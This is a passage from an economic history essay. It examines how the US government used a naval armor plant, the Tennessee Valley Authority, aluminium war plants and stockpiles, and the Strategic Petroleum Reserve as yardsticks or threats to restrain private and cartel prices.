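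Congress did not take the offer. On May 31, 1916 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment that would have made the plant conditional on the firms' conduct. The Federal Trade Commission would have examined the firms' costs and named a fair price, and the Navy could have spent the money on a plant only if the firms refused to open their books or failed to accept the price within 30 days. The amendment resembled the arrangement that Delbono and Lambertini modelled, in which the government steps in only if firms go on colluding. Once the House had decided to build the plant regardless of what the firms did, they had little to gain by making concessions.

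But Daniels, who supported the plant, suspected that the price would soon be "soaring" again if the government gave up its plan. Democrats in the Senate argued that the plant would be worth its full cost even if it never operated, according to the newspaper report *Government's Armor Plate*. A finished plant would be a more lasting threat than a bill, which Congress would have to pass again.

### Seventeen years in reserve

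The Act became law on August 29, 1916. The Navy chose a site at South Charleston, West Virginia, far from the coast and close to railways, natural gas and river water. According to *Rendered Obsolete* (Salisbury, 2006), local people raised about $311,000 to buy most of the land and give it to the government.

A projectile factory came first, and builders did not break ground for the armor plant until October 1, 1918, six weeks before the First World War ended. Workers first poured steel there on February 2, 1921. A year later the main naval powers signed the Washington naval treaty, which limited their battleships and so removed most of the demand for armor. Three days after the signing, the Navy stopped construction, with the plant nearly finished.

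American Heritage says that the plant ran millions of dollars over budget and made a single batch of armor, at nearly twice the private price. One batch from an unfinished plant is weak evidence of what armor would have cost if the plant had made 20,000 tons a year. Because it made only that batch, the plant never competed with the private firms for a share of the Navy's orders.

The Navy kept the works ready for use, with a guard of marines and a maintenance crew of 35. In 1937 a West Virginia congressman proposed selling them, but Franklin Roosevelt, by then president, decided to keep them. In *Birch rod to arsenal*, a doctoral dissertation on the plant, Camp (2002) argues that the government used the idle factory as a "birch rod" to force fair labor standards on private industry. If so, the threat of public production had some effect between the wars, though on labor standards rather than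 the price of armor.

In 1939 the Navy brought in Carnegie-Illinois Steel to revive and run the armor works. The company was the successor to Carnegie, one of the three firms the plant was supposed to check. Camp describes an agreement to operate the plant for the government in return for costs plus a fixed fee, rather than a lease. Later contracts, the largest worth $45 million, tripled the size of the armor works.

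The choice of operator is not very surprising, since the Bureau of Ordnance had warned in 1913 that a government plant would depend on highly paid metallurgists and furnace experts. The Navy could not train its own while the factory was idle. The government could decide how much capacity to build, but it still needed a private armor maker to run the plant. It was also buying on terms much like those Bethlehem had offered in June 1916, except that it had now paid for the factory as well. The contracts ended with the war in 1945, and the Navy sold the site in 1961.

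### A yardstick without measurements

Camp concludes that the plant failed in its purpose but pioneered the yardstick principle, which Roosevelt later used in creating the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. Roosevelt had been Daniels's assistant secretary at the Navy Department and knew the armor dispute firsthand.

The first half of that judgement is hard to dispute, but the second half is more true of the idea than of the plant itself, which never produced a cost figure that the Navy could fairly use to challenge private bids. The House had also rejected a proposal to have accountants record all the plant's expenses and its monthly cost per ton. Bethlehem Steel protested, with some justice, that the public would never learn what government armor cost.

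The Navy's cost estimates served as a yardstick more than its factory did. The gap between $314 and $454 gave Daniels an argument to make to Congress, but the steelmakers could always reply that the lower figure left something out. Roosevelt worked under Daniels for years, so the armor dispute probably influenced him, but that doesn't prove he took the yardstick idea from it. He could have learned from the dispute how effective a cost comparison was in politics, but he had not yet seen a public plant supply one.

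## The Tennessee Valley Authority as a yardstick for electricity prices

On September 21, 1932, Franklin Roosevelt, then governor of New York and a candidate for president, proposed two ways for public power to restrain private electric companies (*Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, 1932). The first was a "yardstick" for electricity prices, which a few large government dams would provide. The second was a "birch rod" in the cupboard, the right of any town unhappy with its electric company to vote for a service of its own. Roosevelt expected that in most places the right alone would keep rates low.

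Roosevelt did not clearly separate the yardstick from the birch rod (he also called a town's own plant a yardstick), but they have different requirements. A yardstick has to exist, and people have to trust its accounts. The birch rod works as a threat, so companies only have to believe that voters could set up a public plant.

### One company to a town

Roosevelt's target was local monopolies rather than a price-fixing cartel. Most households had only one possible supplier, and companies in different towns did not compete for the same customers, so they had no need to agree on a price. But a few holding companies owned controlling shares in many of these monopolies. Roosevelt cited a federal finding that ten groups served 12,478 communities with more than 42 million people.

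State commissions regulated electricity rates and generally let a company earn a fair return on its capital, which gave companies a reason to overstate that capital. If a plant cost $10 million but the company valued it at $15 million, a 7 percent return came to $1.05 million a year instead of $700,000, and customers paid the difference. Roosevelt said that federal investigators had found $520 million of such inflated values with their work only partly finished. He also complained that power companies had often chosen the commissioners. Even an honest commission would have found an outside measure of what electricity cost useful.

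Franklin Roosevelt did not want the government to own the whole electricity industry. Private companies would have the first chance to carry and sell the power from public dams, and the government would do so itself only if they refused to give good service at a reasonable price. In the Tennessee Valley, the government started carrying and selling power almost at once.

### Building the yardstick

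Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama, was one of the four sites Roosevelt named. The government had begun building a dam and two nitrate plants there during the First World War to supply explosives. *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024) puts their cost at about $129 million and describes more than a decade of argument over who should run them. Herbert Hoover vetoed one plan for public operation in 1931. *Socialism for Red States in the Electric Utility Industry* (Schmalensee, 2016) quotes Hoover's objection that the government should protect the public by regulating power companies, not by competing with them.

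Roosevelt signed the Tennessee Valley Authority Act in May 1933. The act created a federal corporation to develop the Tennessee River and sell surplus power, giving towns and non-profit cooperatives preference over private companies.

The Authority published its first rates that September, when it had hardly sold any electricity, and set them at about half the usual American level. Neuburger cites two accounts of how the rates were chosen. The Twentieth Century Fund, a research foundation, pointed to operating records from the dam at Muscle Shoals, the results of low rates at a public plant in Tacoma, and a three-year study of distribution costs in New York. The historian Thomas McCraw found that the economists had rushed the work, taken short cuts and relied largely on intuition. Both accounts may be right, since the economists could have had good data on local lines and still had to guess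 at much of the rest.

The rates would have lost money if customers had kept using as little electricity as before, about 600 kilowatt-hours a year for an average household. The Authority was betting that cheap power would make people use more, which would lower the cost per kilowatt-hour. Suppose it costs $20 a year to keep a house connected, plus half a cent for each kilowatt-hour. A house using 600 kilowatt-hours costs $23 a year to serve, while one using 1,800 costs $29. At a price of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the supplier loses $11 on the first house and makes $7 on the second.

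The published rates therefore showed what electricity might cost if people used much more of it, not what it cost a private company in 1933. Daniels's estimates for the armor plant, a forerunner of the Authority, had a similar weakness because they assumed full production. Cheaper armor would not have led the Navy to order many more battleships, but households did use more electricity when it was cheap. According to Financial History (2022), annual use doubled between 1933 and 1936 in most of the areas the Authority served. The Authority's power business lost about $310,000 in each of fiscal years 1937 and 1938, then earned $1.4 million in 1939.

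The Authority sold power to towns and cooperatives, which owned the local lines and made most of the sales to households. Tupelo, Mississippi, which already had its own lines and was fairly close to the dam, signed up in 1933. Under the standard contract, a town bought all its power from the Authority for twenty years and charged its residents rates that the Authority set. The town had to cover running costs, interest and a reserve for replacing equipment from this income. It could also pay itself a limited return and a sum in place of taxes. Anything left over went towards lower rates or paying off debt.

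Each town was thus a separate test of whether a distributor could cover its costs at the published price. By 1950, about a quarter of the distributors had adopted rates substantially below the original ones. Some others needed surcharges at first, but most dropped them when they could. This is fairly good evidence that the retail rates covered the cost of running local lines, given the wholesale price that towns paid the Authority for power. The fairness of that wholesale price was much harder to judge.

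### How much of a dam is for power?

The Authority's dams controlled floods and deepened the river for boats as well as generating electricity. The turbines were clearly a cost of electricity and the locks a cost of navigation, but each dam's wall served all three purposes. Accountants could divide the wall's cost in several reasonable ways, and each gave a different cost for electricity.

Suppose a dam has $10 million of generating equipment and a wall that cost $20 million. It produces 500 million kilowatt-hours a year, and its owner has to recover 6 percent of the investment annually. If power customers cover the equipment and a quarter of the wall, their share of the investment is $15 million, and they must pay 0.18 cents per kilowatt-hour. If they cover the equipment and three quarters of the wall, they must pay 0.30 cents, or two thirds more.

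McCraw, quoted by Neuburger, called the Authority's valuation of the dam at Muscle Shoals "essentially arbitrary", though its electricity rates depended on that valuation. The Authority also had a legal reason to stress the dams' purposes other than power. Opponents argued that the Constitution did not allow the federal government to go into the power business, so in 1935 Congress directed the Authority to run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control. In 1938 a federal court accepted the argument that these were its main aims on the river. The same argument could also justify charging power customers a smaller share of each dam's cost.

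In the example, the choice of method of accounting for the dams changes the cost by 0.12 cents, only 6 percent of a household's retail price of 2 cents. If the real proportions were similar, favourable accounting can't explain why the Authority's rates were half the national level.

### Taxes and cheap capital

Private companies made the broader complaint that a government business paid no taxes or interest on its investment and set nothing aside for depreciation, so its prices could not be used to judge theirs. Time's *T. V. A. Rates*, a report on the first rate schedule, described this as the usual attack on any public enterprise and noted that the Authority had taken steps to answer it in advance.

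The contracts with towns were part of the answer, since they made local systems cover interest and depreciation and allowed for payments in place of taxes. The 1935 law also called for the Authority to set rates that would bring in more than the cost of producing the power when its plants ran at normal capacity. Congress wanted the business to support itself and pay back its cost as soon as practicable. Defenders later pointed out that the Authority's 1950 earnings would have covered corporate income tax and still left a return for the government.

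The complaint about cheap capital is harder to answer. A hydroelectric dam burns no fuel, so most of its cost is the return on the money spent to build it. The owner of a $100 million dam must earn $3 million a year to cover that return if it can borrow at 3 percent, and $6 million if investors demand 6 percent. A private company could build and run the same dam just as well and still have to charge nearly twice as much for its output. Schmalensee explains that the Authority can still borrow cheaply because investors expect Washington to stand behind its debts, which leaves taxpayers carrying some of the risk. He cites a government estimate that put the 2010 subsidy to all federal electric utilities at between $119 million and $668 million. That range is too wide to adjust the Authority's rates precisely enough for a fair comparison.

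A private company ordered by a regulator to match the Authority's prices might therefore have been unable to do so. Neuburger cites a 1984 federal appeals court opinion that called the yardstick something of a failure because utilities' rates are so difficult to compare. The objection is much weaker against the birch rod, because a town choosing between suppliers cares what it will pay, and a company about to lose the town has to respond to the public price even if taxpayers are subsidising it.

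### Rates in and around the Valley

The Authority's main private neighbours were Alabama Power and the Tennessee Electric Power Company. Both belonged to the holding company Commonwealth and Southern, whose president was Wendell Willkie. Financial History reports that private companies in the area, including these two, cut their rates by an average of 30 percent. Their customers used more electricity, and the companies continued to make respectable profits.

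This is the most direct evidence that the Authority affected private prices. If a company can cut its rates by 30 percent and stay profitable, either it was charging too much before or it had failed to see that lower rates would bring in enough extra sales to make up for the cut. In the second case, the Authority showed neighbouring companies that their customers would buy more at lower rates, rather than exposing the companies' costs. A private company might have been slow to try this itself, because its shareholders would have borne any loss.

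The price cuts don't show how much was due to the yardstick and how much to the threat of losing customers. Willkie's companies had to explain why they charged more than the Authority, but they also risked losing whole towns to it. The Public Works Administration, another federal agency, was offering towns loans and grants to build their own lines, even where a private company already had lines.

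Between 1933 and 1950 the average rate fell by 75 percent for customers of the Authority's power and by 47 percent nationally. Average household use rose by 413 percent in the Authority's area and by 194 percent across the country. Some of the drop in the Valley's rates would surely have happened without the Authority, though the Authority may also have contributed to the national decline. In 1965 it claimed that the influence of its low rates spread outward like ripples in a pond, a line that Kitchens (2014) quotes in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*. He compared counties over time and found that the Authority had little effect on economic growth in the South between 1929 and 1955. His finding weakens the larger claims made for cheap public power, though it does not settle what happened to prices.

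### Comparing public and private prices across the country

*Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (Emmons, 1993) examines Roosevelt's electricity policy as a whole. Roosevelt let many other industries cooperate in ways that resembled cartels, but he introduced several forms of direct and indirect competition in electricity. Emmons's statistical analysis suggests that this worked better than the traditional approach of regulating each utility as a natural monopoly.

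For *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance* (1997), Emmons used data from 1930 and 1942, before and after Roosevelt's main reforms, on utilities serving cities of at least 50,000 people. People buy more electricity when it is cheaper, and the amount they buy changes the supplier's unit cost, so Emmons estimated supply and demand together. He found that regulation, public ownership and competition all helped to lower prices.

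*Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) covers a much larger group, more than 15,000 markets that accounted for nearly all the electricity generated for American homes. It compares what public and private suppliers charged for typical amounts of monthly use. The difference was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940.

Large cities may explain why the results differ. A public plant in a big city could be large enough to produce power cheaply, and two suppliers had a better chance of surviving there. Most of the 15,000 markets were much smaller, and a public plant had fewer of these advantages in them.

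Kitchens and Jaworski attribute the absence of a gap partly to the threat of public ownership. They argue that private companies kept their prices down because dissatisfied customers could press their town to take over the service, while elections and the growth of private supply restrained public plants. Voters did use this option. Schmalensee cites a count of more than 550 local elections on municipal ownership between 1934 and 1939.

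If this reading is right, most of the credit belongs to the threat that towns would set up their own electricity service, Roosevelt's "birch rod", rather than to the Authority. In 1935 the Authority sold about 100 million kilowatt-hours, less than 3 percent of what it sold in 1940, and the national gap was already small. Many states had recognised a town's right to set up its own service before Roosevelt spoke in Portland. The federal government later made the threat more believable by offering towns cheap power and money for lines.

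### What else could have closed the gap?

Public and private suppliers might have charged similar prices because they had similar costs. They used much the same equipment. Regulators also limited private rates in many places, and Emmons found that this lowered prices. Some public systems depended on private companies for their electricity, including the few towns and cooperatives in the Tennessee Valley that had their own lines before 1933. A high private wholesale price would have raised their rates too.

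Equal prices could also mean that both kinds of supplier were charging too much. A town might run its plant badly, or use the profits to keep local taxes down. Kitchens and Jaworski think voters limited this, but a price comparison alone can't show whether they did.

Towns switching from private to public power could have produced the same pattern without any private company cutting its rates. Suppose three private companies charge 4, 5 and 9 cents in three towns, and the 9-cent town votes for a public plant that charges 4.5 cents. The average private price drops from 6 cents to 4.5, the same as the public price, although neither remaining company has changed its rates. Public ownership has helped one town, but there has been no threat effect.

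If the threat of a switch to public power was real, private rates should have fallen most where switching was easiest, such as in towns whose neighbours had just voted for public power. The 30 percent cuts around the Valley fit that prediction well. The national figures are consistent with it, but also with the other explanations.

### Buying out the rival

The Authority at first tried to share the region with private companies. In 1934 it agreed to buy some lines belonging to Commonwealth and Southern and to another holding company, Electric Bond and Share. In return, it promised not to serve their existing customers outside the area it was taking over. The deal divided territory much as private cartels do, and it limited the competition the Authority could offer.

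The arrangement broke down once the companies found that lawsuits could hold the Authority back. In December 1936 a court blocked some of its operations for just over a year. But the companies lost three times in the Supreme Court, which ruled in January 1939 that they had no right to protection from this kind of competition.

Willkie was already trying to sell. He had asked $90 million for Tennessee Electric Power, and David Lilienthal, the director in charge of the Authority's power programme, had offered $57 million. A month after the ruling they agreed on $78.4 million. That August the Authority paid $44.7 million of it, and 33 towns and cooperatives paid the rest. Neuburger cites an account in which the lawsuits, though unsuccessful, let Commonwealth and Southern sell for double the price it had first negotiated.

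The two sides probably could not have gone on competing for the same homes. A second set of lines down every street would have been expensive, and a town that wanted the Authority's power had little use for the old company except to buy its wires. After the sale, most households in the area again had only one possible supplier, though it was now their own town or cooperative, selling federal power at a low price. Anyone comparing public rates with private ones had to look outside the territory, where costs might be different.

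### The fence

The Authority kept growing after the war. It began building coal plants in 1949, and private companies nearby feared that it would soon move into their territory. In 1959 Congress stopped funding its power business and let it issue bonds instead. In exchange, the law barred it from supplying places outside the area where it had been the main source of power in July 1957. This boundary became known as the fence. Neuburger retells a story in which President Eisenhower complained that private utility presidents were telephoning him at night to urge him to sign the bill. Their calls suggest that they had taken the possibility of expansion seriously.

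The Authority remained a yardstick after 1959, but it could no longer threaten to take customers outside its legal service boundary, known as the "fence". A dissatisfied town outside the fence could still build its own plant but could not buy power from the Authority.

The fence also came to protect the Authority from competition. Since 1992, federal law has prevented regulators from ordering it to carry other suppliers' power over its lines to customers inside the boundary. A town that wants to switch suppliers may therefore have to build its own power line across the boundary. Schmalensee calculates that federal power makes up about 94 percent of electricity sales in Tennessee.

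### How the Authority's rates look now

The Authority's costs rose sharply when it tried to build seventeen nuclear reactors, starting in 1966. Demand grew much more slowly than it had expected, and it abandoned many of the reactors. It raised household rates for the first time in 1967, then by 23 percent in 1970, by 9 percent in 1972, and at least seven more times in the 1980s. Its debt peaked at $27.4 billion in 1997.

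The Authority kept its customers loyal with low rates in the 1930s, but later relied more on contracts. Under terms it introduced in 2019, a local distributor gets a 3.1 percent discount on most of its wholesale bill but must give twenty years' notice to leave, and the contract renews automatically every year. By Neuburger's count, 147 of about 153 distributors have signed. In 2021 four distributors asked federal regulators to make the Authority carry power from other suppliers, but the regulators refused.

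No state or federal agency routinely reviews the Authority's rates, so customers who think they are paying too much mostly have to turn to Congress. In *Electricity Prices in the Tennessee Valley*, a report for a clean-energy group, Whited and Woolf (2018) found that average household prices rose by more than 5 percent between 2011 and 2016 while industrial prices fell by about 20 percent. At other utilities in the region, household prices rose at a similar pace but industrial prices did not fall comparably. The 1933 Act had made households and farms the main beneficiaries and industry a secondary purpose. Whited and Woolf could not tell whether costs justified the shift, because they had no access to the Authority's study of what each group costs to serve.

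Similar complaints have followed the growth of data centres. The Authority earned $965 million in the first nine months of its 2026 fiscal year, $220 million more than a year earlier. DiGangi (2026), in *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA's net income*, attributes the increase to sales to data centres. In August 2026 the board raised rates for data centres by about 10 percent, phased in over three years, according to Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026). The Authority presented the board's decisions as protection for consumers, but Eggers (2026), in *Will utility bills rise from data centers?*, reported that it had not published the calculations behind the new charges, so households could not check whether they would pay some of the data centres' costs.

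## Aluminium: rivals created by the government, then a stockpile used against them

The Tennessee Valley Authority stayed in public hands, but the American government handed the aluminium plants it had built during the Second World War to two private companies so that they would compete with the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa).

From 1909 to 1940 Alcoa was the only American company to smelt aluminium from ore. Buyers could turn to imports or scrap, but in the mid-1930s Alcoa still had more than 90 percent of the market for new metal. It also competed with its own customers, the independent firms that rolled aluminium into sheet. Federal investigators suspected it of squeezing them by raising the price of its metal while cutting the price of its sheet. According to *Second break-up* (Hanners, 2017), a chapter from a history of the industry, four of the eight rival sheet makers had disappeared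 by 1932.

The government sued Alcoa in 1937 and lost at trial, but in March 1945 an appeals court ruled that the company had illegally monopolised the market for aluminium ingots. The appeals judges did not break up the company. Judge John Knox of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, who took over the case, explained in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950) that the appeals judges first wanted to see what became of the government's war plants. Under a 1944 law, officials were to dispose of these plants in a way that encouraged competition.

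### What Reynolds and Kaiser got

Alcoa had built and run the plants for the government, so few other firms knew how to operate them. Officials wanted buyers with enough money and skill to survive, and settled on Reynolds Metals and a company owned by the industrialist Henry Kaiser. Reynolds had opened its own smelters in 1941 and owed a federal lending agency $34 million.

Stuart Symington, who ran the disposal programme, at first wanted the government to bear most of the operators' losses. Time reported that Reynolds instead got a five-year lease without a subsidy. But the rent for one smelter, which had cost $29 million, was between $535,000 and $1,070,000 a year. This was only about 2 to 4 percent of the smelter's cost, so the lease may have included a subsidy.

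Even with cheap plants, Reynolds and Kaiser depended on Alcoa. One of the Reynolds plants made alumina, the oxide from which smelters produce the metal, and it used low-grade ore that required a process Alcoa had patented. Symington accused Alcoa of blocking the lease by refusing to license the patents, though Time later reported that the two sides were on much friendlier terms. Kaiser bought 92 percent of its ore from Alcoa in 1949 and ended that dependence only by opening mines in Jamaica.

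The leases gave both newcomers a trial period. In 1949 Kaiser bought its three plants for $36 million, and Reynolds bought four for $50.8 million. Both prices were 39.39 percent of what the government counted as the original cost, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical Corporation v. United States* (1961). Kaiser had a letter promising that Reynolds would not get better terms, and it later sued over several differences between the two deals. It won $583,549 because the government had forgiven Reynolds more rent.

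By then Alcoa had about 46 percent of American smelting capacity. In 1950 Judge Knox refused to break it up or to declare that competition had returned. He ordered its main shareholders to choose between their stock in Alcoa and in its Canadian sister company. Alcoa's share was still about 44 percent in 1955, when Reynolds and Kaiser had about 26 percent each.

The experience of two smaller firms suggests that the discount on the plants mattered. In the early 1950s the government offered Apex Smelting and the Wheland Company tax breaks and a guaranteed market if they built smelters of their own. Each project would have cost about $85 million, and each firm was worth less than $5 million. Apex calculated that it could not make a profit at the going price of 18 cents a pound, and Wheland could not raise the money. Anaconda, a copper company worth $701 million, did build a smelter.

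The new rivals' effect on prices is less clear. A second chapter, *The war and consumer economies* (Hanners, 2017), reports that the price of aluminium rose by only 20 percent between 1939 and 1955, while the cost of building a smelter quadrupled. Competition may have helped keep the price down, but so did tax breaks, and the government controlled the price directly for two years during the Korean War.

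### How the government came to own so much metal

The Korean War also produced the stockpile. To get more smelters built, the government let companies write off most of the cost against tax within five years. It also promised to buy any output from the new plants that they could not sell, up to five years' worth, at the prevailing price. The contracts appear in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, a 1957 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York and one of the last in the Alcoa case.

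The guarantee helped the newcomers to grow, but it also protected the industry's prices. A company with unsold metal normally has to cut its price or its output, but under these contracts it could sell the metal to the government at full price. In 1957 a senator complained that producers were selling their surplus to the stockpile while still buying aluminium from Canada.

For fifteen years after the guarantee ended, the contracts did require the companies to keep offering part of their new output to manufacturers without smelters. This gave those manufacturers a supply of metal, but not a low price.

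Deliveries to the stockpile stopped in 1963, when it held nearly 2 million tons. By then military planners had decided they needed much less, and by 1965 the government counted 1.4 million tons as surplus, about half of what American smelters could make in a year.

### Two weeks in the autumn of 1965

At the end of October 1965 Olin, Reynolds and Kaiser announced that they would raise the price of aluminium by half a cent, to 25 cents a pound. All three had entered the industry or grown in it with government help, Reynolds and Kaiser through the war plants and Olin through tax write-offs.

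*Aluminium Surplus* (The Press, 1965) reported that on October 31 President Lyndon Johnson discussed the surplus with his aides by telephone from his Texas ranch and ordered a meeting about how to dispose of it. The announcement did not mention prices, but unnamed officials told the New York Times that Johnson was "sputtering mad", and the Times connected the two events. Johnson's press secretary replied that the meeting was one of a series that had begun in January.

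Over the following week, officials proposed five plans for the companies to buy the surplus. The companies rejected all five, according to Time's *Prices*. The government said it would sell 100,000 tons anyway. Alcoa then joined the price rise.

On November 6, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubled the planned sale to 200,000 tons, to take place during 1966. He denied that this had anything to do with the price of aluminium. At the same press conference, he and Johnson's chief economic adviser, Gardner Ackley, called the price rises unjustified and inflationary.

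Johnson secretly recorded many of his telephone calls, and archivists have published short summaries of them. On Sunday he told a reporter, John Pomfret, that the stockpile release was meant to supply the war in Vietnam, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 9109* (1965). But they also discussed the industry's rising profits and war profiteering, according to the Miller Center's *Conversation with John Pomfret* (1965).

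Alcoa's higher price took effect on Monday, November 8. That morning Johnson spoke to Joseph Califano, the aide coordinating the response. According to the LBJ Presidential Library summary, officials had concerns about going ahead with the stockpile release, and Johnson suggested that McNamara meet Alcoa's president, John Harper. The same day Buford Ellington, who ran the government's emergency planning office, asked Harper about withdrawing the increase and suggested that he see McNamara. The two men also discussed the price at which the government would sell its metal, according to the Miller Center.

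Alcoa's chief negotiator had promised that the industry would stand by its prices. McNamara signalled that the government might sell 300,000 tons, and Harper hurried to the Pentagon, then went back the next day.

On the evening of November 10, McNamara telephoned Johnson and said that Harper had agreed to withdraw the increase and that he expected Kaiser and Reynolds to do the same (LBJ Presidential Library). McNamara called reporters in that night. Reynolds followed Alcoa within two hours, and the other companies soon after.

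### Was the sale about prices?

The government had some basis for denying that the sale had anything to do with prices. It had been releasing small amounts of aluminium since 1963, and it wanted to get rid of the surplus. But Califano (1987) contradicted the denial in *Interview XIV*, recalling that officials had expected 200,000 tons to "break the price" by itself, and that it was not enough.

McNamara also told reporters that Alcoa had started the talks (Oshawa Times, 1965). The summary of Ellington's call suggests otherwise. But another summary from that morning mentions contacts with the industry about a possible retreat, so the companies may have made an approach of their own.

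### Did the companies have a case?

The producers said their prices had not kept up with their costs. They had raised prices three times in two years, but wages had gone up faster. According to Time, the industry was earning only 4.9 percent on its investment, and the new price would still have been a cent below its 1960 peak. Some government economists privately thought aluminium had as good a case for an increase as any industry. Ackley disagreed and told Johnson that the industry's profits were high.

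The companies do not seem to have been holding back output, as a cartel would. American smelters were running at close to full capacity in 1965 and still could not meet demand, so firms would probably have raised their prices even if they were competing. The companies may have been colluding, since they raised prices within days of one another, but the shortage is enough to explain the increase. Johnson's main concern was inflation, and he was particularly worried that steel companies would raise their prices next if the aluminium increase stood.

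The episode is therefore better evidence about whether a stockpile can hold a price down than about whether it can break up a cartel.

### How much did the stockpile matter?

Resources, a review published by the research institute Resources for the Future, judged soon afterwards that the announcements of larger stockpile sales were "the major factor" in stopping the increase. There are reasons to doubt that the metal alone could have stopped it.

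The law required the government to sell at the market price, so it could lower the price only by adding supply, not by undercutting the companies. The 200,000 tons was less than the country expected to import in 1966, and about equal to the expected growth in military demand. Buyers were already short of metal, so much of the government's aluminium would have gone to customers the producers could not serve. Commerce Secretary John Connor opposed the plan as unworkable.

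The price increase of half a cent a pound was worth roughly $27 million to the companies on a full year's output of 2.7 million tons. They would have lost as much if government metal had replaced 300,000 tons of their own sales at a profit of 4.5 cents a pound, or 200,000 tons at 6.75 cents. The threat of the larger sale could plausibly have outweighed the price increase, but only if the metal took sales away from the companies. That was more likely after the boom than during it, and a company planning new smelters would have had to consider both periods.

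The government was also the industry's largest customer. When McNamara announced Alcoa's retreat, he pointed out that he expected the Defense Department to buy between 300,000 and 400,000 tons in 1966, twice as much as in 1965. The government could supply defence contractors from its stockpile instead of buying from the aluminium companies, which made it easier to threaten those companies with lost orders. However, it had no plants to turn the metal into finished parts.

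Alcoa gave a different explanation. It said it still considered the increase justified, but had cancelled it because the government insisted that higher prices would harm the economy during a war. Having just given in, Alcoa had a reason to present its decision as patriotic. But officials had been talking about war profiteering for days, and that accusation could hurt a company regardless of how much metal the government sold.

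In steel, by comparison, the government had no stockpile to sell. When Bethlehem Steel raised the price of structural steel at the end of December 1965, the White House sent telegrams to the other producers, lined up critical statements from congressmen and accused the company of opening itself to charges of profiteering. Officials also looked for ways to use less structural steel in government buildings, including replacing it with aluminium. Califano (1988), in *Interview XXX*, thought the loss of government orders would have had only a limited economic effect and served mainly as a signal. He also believed, but was not certain, that an intermediary had hinted to executives that the tax authorities might examine their expense accounts.

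Under this pressure, U.S. Steel compromised by announcing a smaller increase of $2.75 a ton and cutting the price of another product in California. Time reported that other producers had to follow. Aluminium companies, by contrast, had given up their whole increase. The stockpile may explain the difference, but steel was a much larger industry and the government had already shown it would fight, so this one comparison can't show whether it does.

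Copper companies withdrew a 2-cent price increase in the same month, but too many things happened at once to credit any one of them. Johnson had sent an envoy to persuade Chile to lower its price. In Califano's recollection, the government had no copper stockpile large enough to use. The Senate Finance Committee, however, recorded a release of about 200,000 tons that November, along with tighter export controls and a request for stricter rules on speculation.

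The stockpile most likely strengthened pressure that the aluminium companies already found hard to resist. McNamara could increase the planned sales when they refused and offer to limit them when they gave in. On the night Alcoa retreated, he said that the government would resume talks on an orderly disposal of the surplus and could probably keep sales below 200,000 tons. The companies lost half a cent a pound but avoided the larger sale, at least for the moment.

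### The second attempt

In 1966 the government released 326,000 tons of aluminium, more than McNamara had threatened to sell. Early in 1967 the producers tried again to raise their prices, after increases in several other metals. Ackley criticised an "ill-timed sequence of price increases", but Time magazine thought he sounded more sorry than angry. This time the government did not threaten to sell more metal.

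The stockpile had not run out. The government sold more than 1.2 million tons in 1973 and 1974, so it must still have had at least that much in 1967. But a threat to sell has less effect once the sales are happening anyway. If the companies expected the government to sell its surplus steadily, whatever they charged, they could plan around those sales, as a cartel can with any fixed public supply. Keeping their prices down would not reduce the amount sold.

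Politics had changed too. In 1965 Johnson wanted to make an example of one industry before others raised their prices. By 1967 the prices of several metals had already risen, so fighting over aluminium alone would have achieved less. Businessmen had also resented the first confrontation, which made a second politically riskier. The sources don't show which of these reasons mattered most to Johnson. The stockpile might have worked again if he had been willing to use it.

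The choice did not last. By 1976 the government had only 31,500 tons left, and in 1980 its emergency agency recommended rebuilding the stock to 700,000 tons. That would have made the government a large buyer again, which would have helped the producers keep their prices up.

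## Oil reserves against OPEC

The American government had acquired most of its aluminium by promising to buy what producers could not sell, but it built its oil reserve deliberately. It did so after Arab exporters cut off shipments in October 1973 and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. Those exporters belonged to the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose member governments coordinate how much oil they produce. Importing countries could hardly prosecute other governments for fixing prices, so a stockpile was one of their few tools.

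Congress authorised the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975 to soften severe supply disruptions and meet the country's obligations to other importers, not to fight a cartel. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, likens the reserve to an insurance policy against events such as natural disasters, sabotage and international instability. If OPEC keeps its output low year after year, it is not obviously causing a disruption. But the 1973 embargo was also a decision by exporters, so the distinction between a disruption and cartel conduct was unclear from the start.

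### How a release works

The oil sits in 60 salt caverns at four sites in Texas and Louisiana. Operators pump water into the bottom of a cavern to push the oil up into pipelines. They can empty the caverns about six times faster than they can fill them. The president can order a sale when a supply interruption meets the legal criteria. The Energy Department can also lend oil to companies, which later return it with extra barrels, and Congress can order sales to raise money.

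Importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 to coordinate their responses to oil supply disruptions. It now has 32 members, each of which must hold stocks equal to 90 days of its net imports. When they agree on a joint release, each member contributes a share, and the American share is just over 40 percent. The United States now exports more petroleum than it imports, so the 90-day rule no longer binds it, but the other members still expect it to take part.

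GAO counts four joint releases in which the United States took part before 2026. They followed the Gulf War in 1991 (17.3 million barrels from the United States), Hurricane Katrina in 2005 (11 million), the fighting in Libya in 2011 (30.6 million) and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (180 million). None was a response to an ordinary OPEC production cut.

### Buying high and selling low

In *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1977) examined whether a reserve could hold down a cartel's price. They modeled a government that buys from the cartel in one year and sells the stock in the next. In their basic model, neither side can make binding threats or promises.

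Suppose the number of units buyers want each year is 100 minus the price, and production costs nothing. Without a stockpile, the cartel charges 50 every year. If the government can keep a stockpile and interest is 5 percent, the government stores 27.6 units in the first year and the cartel charges 51.70. When the government sells those units in the second year, buyers need less from the cartel, so the cartel's most profitable response is to cut its price to 36.20. The government loses about 430 on the stock, but buyers gain more than that from the lower price. No private trader would do this, because the trader would bear the whole loss while others benefited from the lower price.

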